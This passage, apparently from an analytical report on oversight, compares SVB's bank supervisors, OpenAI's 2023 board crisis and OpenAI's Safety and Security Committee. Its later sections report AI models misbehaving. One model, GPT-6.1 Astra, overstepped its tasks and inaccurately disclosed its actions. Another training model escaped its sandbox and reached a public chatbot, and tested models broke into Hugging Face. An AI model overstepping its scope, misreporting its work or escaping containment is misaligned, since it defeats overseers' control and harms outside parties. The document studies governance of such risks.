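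The sponsors of both reviews had an interest in the findings. Barr's review faulted policies adopted under Quarles. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules and hired Starling. In a June letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, critics in Congress wrote that the firm appeared "deeply connected" to Quarles. The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman announced its findings in September. In a separate account, which the law firm Davis Polk compared with Barr's, the inspector general also declined to blame a change of culture under Quarles, and blamed the looser rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. That makes Starling's conclusion about the examiners harder to dismiss as partisan.

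### Process and material risk

Bowman argues that examiners spent too much effort on procedure and too little on the risks that could destroy a bank. In an October 2026 speech, which The Ritz Herald covered in *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said that none of the 54 findings issued to Silicon Valley Bank from 2019 onward addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks.

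This is correct only in a narrower sense, because the published list includes seven findings on those subjects. In those findings, examiners told SVB to improve its plans, tests and models, but not to hold more cash or fewer long-term bonds. In January and February 2023, they were still raising concerns only about how SVB managed liquidity, not about how much it had.

Examiners also had limited time to look at the bonds. Their scheduled hours on SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, and a single examiner might cover interest rates, the bond portfolio and liquidity in two or three weeks. The team grew from about 8 people to a planned 20 after SVB became a large bank. It then postponed a full interest-rate examination until the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first.

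But poor governance was one reason the financial risk grew. SVB's managers reported the interest-rate breaches to a board committee, though the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew of them. An examiner who ignored reporting lines would have missed this. The examiners' mistake was to accept work on better procedures as a substitute for reducing the risk in the meantime.

In November 2025, the Fed issued new principles directing examiners to focus on material financial risks. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*, examiners must now specify in each finding the fault and what would count as fixing it. They should generally close a finding once the bank's internal auditors confirm the fix, if the examiners have rated those auditors satisfactory. SVB's auditors would not have qualified in 2022, but the rule makes the supervisor more dependent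 on that one rating. Under the principles, examiners also should not require banks to place assets at the Fed in advance as a condition of using its emergency lending, although SVB struggled to move collateral there in its last days.

Examiners can now also raise concerns directly with senior supervisors through monthly reports. In October 2026 Bowman announced that five regional leaders would each be accountable for all supervision in their area. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* quotes her calling the existing committees "a source for plausible deniability". A single accountable leader could have settled SVB's rating in 2021, though not necessarily by downgrading the bank. The Fed also has fewer people to examine banks. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) describes a plan to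 cut the supervision staff by roughly 30%.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a supervisor drifts toward the views or interests of those it supervises. It can happen without bribery. An examiner may hope to work for the bank one day, or may adopt its managers' way of describing a problem after years of meetings with them.

The Hill's *Regulators to blame in part for SVB, Signature Bank failures* notes that SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank while it supervised his bank. This was bad for public trust, but the 2023 reviewers found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors. The examiners also accepted the word "operational" for an $18 billion shortfall, which looks more like capture, although fear of being wrong could also explain it.

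Rotation moves examiners to a different bank after a set period, so that they don't become too attached to one bank's managers or to their own past judgments. SVB's change of examiners in 2021 was a rough test of rotation. Within months the new team identified basic liquidity faults that the old team had missed, but it was also larger and had more specialists. It also hesitated to overturn the old team's rating, so its judgment was not entirely fresh. Another drawback of rotation is that the bank's new examiners know less about it. The GAO recommended rotation for the officials who manage large-bank cases at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, and the FDIC disagreed.

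Cooling-off rules restrict the jobs that examiners may take when they leave. Under a 2004 federal law, someone who served as a bank's senior examiner for two or more of their last 12 months in government may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. This makes it harder for a bank to reward leniency with a job. The law does not stop the examiner from joining a different bank or affect careers inside the agency.

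Those careers matter because examiners can also face pressure from their own superiors. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several unnamed people who said that supervisors had sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, warned in the same article that examiners notice when colleagues who push banks harder are not promoted. Rotation and cooling-off periods would not help with pressure from superiors.

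Recording examiners' dissent in writing might help. At two banks that the GAO studied, FDIC examiners complained that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them, according to Reg Report's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). By contrast, the GAO found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has procedures for documenting disagreements between examiners and their supervisors. An inspector general can use such records to check, before a bank fails, who wanted to act and who overruled them.

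## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Unlike the bank examiners, who had a range of powers and were slow to use the stronger ones, OpenAI's board had one very strong power, dismissal, and few reliable ways of finding out what the company's managers were doing. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back.

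Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early funder, who accused Altman and the company of betraying its charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury heard sworn testimony from most of the people involved in the dismissal.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board still governed everything, including the for-profit company that built and sold the models. OpenAI's statement on the dismissal, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), stressed that the independent directors held no equity. They also did not answer to shareholders. Fortune (2023) quotes the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

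Three of OpenAI's six directors were company executives. Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, who was its chair and the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three independents needed one insider's vote to form a majority.

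In a sworn deposition from October 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Ilya Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it became feasible only after several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, which she said they did not do.

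### What directors say they did not know

Several of the complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Some accounts describe it as a joint body with Microsoft and others as OpenAI's own. The first complaint in the table is Toner's, and the last three come from an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

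| Subject | Complaint |
|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter |
| Three changes to GPT-4, winter 2022 | Altman told directors that the safety board had approved all three, but it had approved only one |
| Test of GPT-4 in India | Microsoft ran it without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors |
| OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million | Directors did not know that Altman personally owned it |

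Toner repeated the ChatGPT story under oath. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she also said she wasn't surprised nobody had told her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. Her testimony supports the claim that the test bypassed the review, but whether Altman knew about it and chose not to tell the directors is a separate question.

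In another allegation about the safety board, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip that board's review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. A memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors contains what appears to be the same allegation, about the model GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he had heard this from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review, so his memo does not independently corroborate her testimony.

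Toner told the court that no single incident caused the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board with such doubts cannot rely on explanatory accountability, because it has no reason to believe the explanations.

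### Altman's reply and the law firm's review

Altman denied being dishonest. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that he misled or deceived them, Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. This general denial did not address the individual incidents.

In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did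 not mandate removal". It also found that the board had rushed the decision without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, later said in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. This does not answer the main complaint of the directors who dismissed him, which was that he had misled them. Directors can reasonably lose confidence in an executive who misreports a safety review, even if they think the model is harmless. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, said much the same about the alleged GPT-4 Turbo episode, assuming it happened as Musk's lawyer described.

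The phrase "did not mandate removal" also sets a low standard for keeping a chief executive, because a board may have good reason to dismiss someone it is not obliged to dismiss. The review supported the old board on the central point, concluding that the public statement of 17 November had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it.

OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers tested. The law firm was also working for a board that had taken office as part of the settlement with Altman, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Toner and McCauley said in a statement responding to the review that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*,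 2024).

### Five days in November

In its announcement on Friday 17 November, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as its chair and expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned.

By Saturday, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary and had the papers ready to file, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

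That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed with her.

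Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that on Monday Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, was running OpenAI in Murati's place, and Altman and Brockman had agreed to join Microsoft. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). In a letter reproduced in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They demanded that all the directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman return. Otherwise the signatories might leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, which they said had a position for every OpenAI employee.

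By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, as quoted in Hemmadi's *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (2026). He said he had not been worried about losing his shares. They were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

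The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor became chair. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

Altman, whom the board had just tried to remove, also helped choose its next members, discussing candidates with Microsoft's executives. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his advice and that the board could have ignored it.

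### Why the decision did not hold

The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for that person, and OpenAI depended on staff whose skills other companies wanted.

A threat of mass resignation is often weak, because the first people to leave may end up unemployed while their colleagues stay. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Microsoft was also a plausible place to continue the work, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and Nadella testified that he had wanted to make sure Microsoft had access to the intellectual property the partnership produced.

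Nobody tested the employees' threat to leave. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, especially once nearly everyone else has signed. But losing far fewer than 747 people could have crippled the company, and the directors could not find out how many meant it without taking that risk.

If the staff had left together, their work would also have moved beyond the board's reach, because a company board has authority only over its own company. Toner's reply to the executives makes sense if OpenAI's collapse would have stopped work that the board considered harmful. But if the same people had gone on to build the same models at Microsoft, the board would have lost its control and stopped very little. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because bankers who move to another American bank still work under supervision.

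This limit matters most for the strongest powers. Employees may resign over the dismissal of a leader they admire or a decision that threatens the value of their shares, but they are much less likely to resign because a board asks for a document or delays a release by two weeks.

### Too little information or too little explanation

The board's defenders can argue that it dismissed Altman because nothing milder would have worked. The board usually got its information from Altman, whom it distrusted. He and Brockman were also directors, so the board could hardly have opened a formal inquiry without their knowledge. Sutskever sent his 52-page memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

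In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. If she had left, Altman's critics could have lost their majority, which would help to explain the haste of his dismissal. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' lack of experience "in board matters".

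The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman could have used the same votes to order an investigation or to require written notice of every decision by the Deployment Safety Board. Like the Toronto police board, they had authority they did not use. Within months, the new board adopted some milder measures, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional committees.

An investigation would also have strengthened the case against Altman. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. The memo suggested that the directors talk to particular employees, but Sutskever did not interview them himself and recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. He also repeated a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour, but did not check it with the colleague who was its original source. He later said that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation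 for further investigation".

The directors then told employees their conclusion without giving the evidence for it. According to Hagey, Sutskever expected the staff to cheer. He corrected this under oath, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", but even that expectation was a serious misjudgment. A concrete example, such as the misreported approvals for GPT-4, might have persuaded some employees to wait for Shear's investigation. It might not have been enough, since Altman was still chief executive in 2026 when former colleagues described his conduct in court. By then, however, the board had changed and he had had more than two years to strengthen his position.

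The board's relationship with Altman broke down because the directors lacked information. Their failure to investigate and to explain themselves better explains why the dismissal was reversed so quickly, because employees had little reason to side with directors they barely knew against a leader they knew. Under OpenAI's present structure, supervisors have the milder option of requesting that a model be delayed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified at the same trial that the committee had formally done this twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring.

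## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the state attorneys general

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after it rehired Altman. At first the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board (Carrier Management, 2024). That September the board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution, which OpenAI has not published. By February 2025 the committee could delay a major release until the company resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). This power came only from the board, which could presumably have revoked it.

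That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and promised two state attorneys general that the committee would keep its powers.

### How the restructuring produced two supervisors

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC), while the nonprofit focused on charity in areas such as health care and education. The plan would have given the nonprofit no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware had grounds to object because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent was a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the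 Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

After long negotiations, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that let it alone appoint the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and it can also remove them. In return for this and other commitments, neither California nor Delaware objected to the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records California's terms. The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with largely the same terms.

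OpenAI has two levels of supervision. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the company. Above it, the attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity and can hold both the Foundation and the company to the agreement. Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. Investors could use this power to remove a director they find too cautious, but the Foundation's own shares, about 26% at the time of the restructuring, would make such a vote hard to win.

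### What the committee can learn and do

The directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work better than people, benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance a public purpose against profit. Under OpenAI's rule, a director who wants to delay a release for safety reasons doesn't have to show that the delay is good for business.

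The rule governs directors' reasons but gives the committee no information, and it is difficult to enforce. In Fortune (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, points out that the mission does not explicitly mention safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for it. The company must publish the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission, and the Charter does include long-term safety. But directors can also find reasons in the mission to release a model quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that a safer future is one in which power over AI is widely distributed. A director who believes this could approve a risky release without considering the share price.

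The approval right may be the committee's strongest power. The company and the Foundation must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum does not specify whether the company must get approval before it acts or whether the committee can only veto plans it hears about. If approval is required, the company has to tell the committee its plans and wait for an answer. With only a veto, plans can go ahead unless the committee objects. The right only has to be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract, so it can check the wording.

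The SSC's power over releases is clearer. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore decide that the Preparedness Framework's standard is too low for a particular model, as well as check whether staff applied the Framework correctly.

The SSC's power over training runs and internal tests is uncertain. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, and pausing a training run is one way to reduce a risk. But the memorandum describes the available measures as "up to and including" a halt to releases, which suggests that its drafters saw such a halt as the most drastic measure. It is therefore unclear whether the SSC could forbid a team to restart a test on the afternoon after a sandbox escape.

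The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and cannot be a director of the company. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. This access is broad, but it depends on what managers tell the directors. If Toner's account is correct, Kolter could have seen everything sent to OpenAI's board in 2022 and still not have known that ChatGPT was about to launch.

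The clause closest to an access right requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the support it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to employees, AI models and advanced research. If the two organisations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could presumably use this clause to borrow a security engineer to inspect a repaired sandbox. But the engineer would depend on the company for pay and promotion, and most of the Foundation directors settling any dispute would also sit on the company's board.

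### What the attorneys general can learn and do

The California memorandum gives Bonta's office a separate set of rights.

| Right | What it lets the office do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Question senior company staff quarterly, or more often if needed, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year | The SSC does not have to attend |
| Notice of changes to the SSC | Learn in advance of any material change to the committee's authority | Does not cover how the committee uses its authority |
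| 21-day notices | Examine plans to change the company's control or mission, weaken the Foundation's share rights, or move either headquarters out of California | Does not cover training runs, tests or releases |
| Outside experts | Hire them at the Foundation's expense | They may review only the transactions covered by the 21-day notices |

These rights are strongest on ownership and structure, which is understandable in an agreement that settled a dispute about restructuring. Bonta would have three weeks' notice before the Foundation agreed to move the company's headquarters to Texas, but the memorandum sets no deadline for telling him that a model had escaped a sandbox. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" in connection with the regular meetings. That information could include such an escape, but the memorandum doesn't define "timely". Bonta also couldn't use the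 clause on experts to send an engineer to inspect the sandbox at the Foundation's expense.

Jennings described a more active arrangement in an interview for Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*. She said her office would monitor OpenAI quarterly, and she expected an independent safety expert on the committee to report any problems immediately. But the terms her office published don't require committee members to report problems to her. They also require two directors, including the SSC's chair, to sit only on the Foundation's board, whereas the broadcaster reported that they require two independent members of the SSC.

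The attorneys general can also go to court. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argued that they could intervene if the SSC let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. To prove this, they would need to know the committee's reasons, so the campaign urged them to require written records, made at the time of each important safety decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. The memorandum contains no such requirement. Without those records, an attorney general would have to reconstruct the committee's reasoning from the recollections of directors with an interest in defending it.

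### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit, on 12 May 2026, is the best public evidence of the SSC at work. He said that besides its two formal requests for delay, the committee had often asked for information or more data before a final review, which had also delayed models. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has at least sometimes acted early enough to delay a release, a point the Preparedness Framework leaves open. The informal delays may well be more important than the formal ones, because managers have a strong reason to answer a question promptly if the release has to wait for the answer. The Toronto police chief faced no such pressure when the board's chair asked about the missing men.

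The testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain does not specify which models were delayed, why, or for how long. Some of the delays may have happened before the restructuring, when the committee could already delay releases, so they are not evidence that the memorandum made it stronger. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee's judgment, or that the committee never asked them to give up much. The testimony covers only delays to models and includes no example of the committee changing how staff ran a test.

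### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within the scope of its tasks and in telling users what work it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

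Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, including being less likely to become "lazy" on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would carry on without permission. Supervisors would find this kind of trade-off hard to judge from a summary, because they would need to know how often the model overstepped and what happened when it did.

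There is no public evidence that the SSC took part in the decision. Rai, Mint and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* all cite Jain's explanation, and none mentions the committee. This doesn't rule out a role, because the SSC does not publish its decisions.

On present evidence, OpenAI's own staff decided to shelve the model, and they were willing to do so the day before the company's annual developer conference despite some embarrassment. This can't be counted as a third formal delay alongside the two Kolter had described more than four months earlier. If staff had wanted to release the model anyway, the SSC could have stopped them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have.

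### Part-time directors and unpublished terms

In September 2026 two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, published a detailed assessment through Not For Private Gain of OpenAI's compliance. Both had criticised the restructuring and wanted stronger nonprofit control, but their assessment is still fairly careful. Based on Kolter's testimony, they rate OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases.

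Their most persuasive criticism is that the SSC seems to lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and the groups found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full time on overseeing the company. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive when the groups wrote. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, and the Foundation doesn't need its own laboratory, but the SSC needs people with time to read the company's research in order to judge it.

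On 20 September 2026, a model in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Part-time directors could not be expected to manage such a response, but full-time committee staff could examine the plan for restarting training and tell the directors what questions to ask.

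When the groups wrote, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The groups counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose firm Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique from October 2026, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras.

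The memorandum deals with this overlap mainly through annual training on directors' duties to each board. It also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide which directors have outside interests that could compromise their judgment. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance adequately protects against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project.

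Even a director who served only the Foundation would have some financial reason to favour growth. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain worried that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The conflict is less blatant than if a director owned shares personally, because the money would go to charity, but delaying a release could still cost the Foundation a great deal.

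Critics can't fully assess the committee's powers because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The two groups ask, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Supplying AI to the military would need the committee's attention under a broad definition, but could be an ordinary sale under a narrow one. The groups also point out that OpenAI has not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so it doesn't reflect the committee's power to require safeguards and halt releases.

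The groups are less convincing when they suggest that OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule. They cite the Hugging Face incident and other security failures, but carelessness could cause such failures even if no director considered profit. They are more convincing when they make the narrower point that OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier sandbox failures.

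OpenAI does not appear to have answered the assessment directly. It has said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and credits the attorneys general with helping to strengthen the arrangement. These statements describe the committee's role, but not how many people support it or what its contract covers.

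### Paul Christiano and the second nonprofit-only director

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal reduces the conflict of interest, though the government loses his help with evaluations.

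Both states required the Foundation to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on its board, and gave it a year from the restructuring to comply. Christiano joined the Foundation's board about seven weeks before the deadline. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, not a director, so he meets the requirement as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it.

California's wording leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the chair. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer would not count, and an existing director would have had to leave the company's board. The more natural reading is that the person must be a serving director of the Foundation when the requirement takes effect, and Christiano was. Even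 the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum. The appointment left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

His appointment probably improves the committee's understanding more than its independence from the company, because he can assess technical evidence that many directors would have to take on trust. His observer's seat also gives the SSC a second person at the company's board meetings, where the memorandum guarantees a seat only for the chair.

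Christiano also seems unlikely to defer to OpenAI's optimism. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these numbers were subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that joining the board was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices.

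Christiano thinks the public should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge the SSC that way. He can press the committee from inside to publish its decisions. However, he is one part-time director, and his expertise doesn't make up for the committee's lack of staff.

### The annual mission report

The memorandum's main provision for informing the public requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in early September 2026. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. There is therefore no known annual report that could show what the SSC did in its first year under the agreement.

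OpenAI might argue that its first report is not late, because the memorandum sets no date for it and the company could be waiting to cover a full year. The report might also leave out the SSC, which the memorandum doesn't require it to discuss. OpenAI could fill it with medical research, grants and the number of people using ChatGPT. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode have asked for more useful contents, including the wording of the approval right, the dates and reasons for the committee's interventions, its budget and staff, and how it learned of safety incidents. OpenAI could disclose much of this without revealing how any model works.

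### California turns to the courts

After the Hugging Face incident, Bonta's office went beyond its regular meetings. It opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state complained that OpenAI had responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

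This suggests the meetings had not given the state everything it wanted, though nobody has published what the two sides discussed. But Bonta might have issued a subpoena even after helpful meetings, because prosecutors need documents they can use in court.

On 16 November California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation that supervises it. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It does not claim that OpenAI breached the memorandum. Bonta has to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a nuisance, or that it was unlawful, unfair or deceptive, but he does not have to prove what the mission requires or what the directors were thinking when they made a decision.

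OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A different way of counting could make the total much higher. The more important request is for an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes this request and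 a demand that the company surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. The order could set conditions for training and testing, where the SSC's authority is uncertain and the 21-day notices do not apply.

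## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: what operators decided and who was told

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but the decisions that led to the Hugging Face breach were about tests. OpenAI's staff were measuring how well the company's models could break into software, and they had several reasons to stop. One team saw warning signs in late May. On 27 June on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. On 7 July testing restarted after a server crash, and four days later the models broke into Hugging Face.

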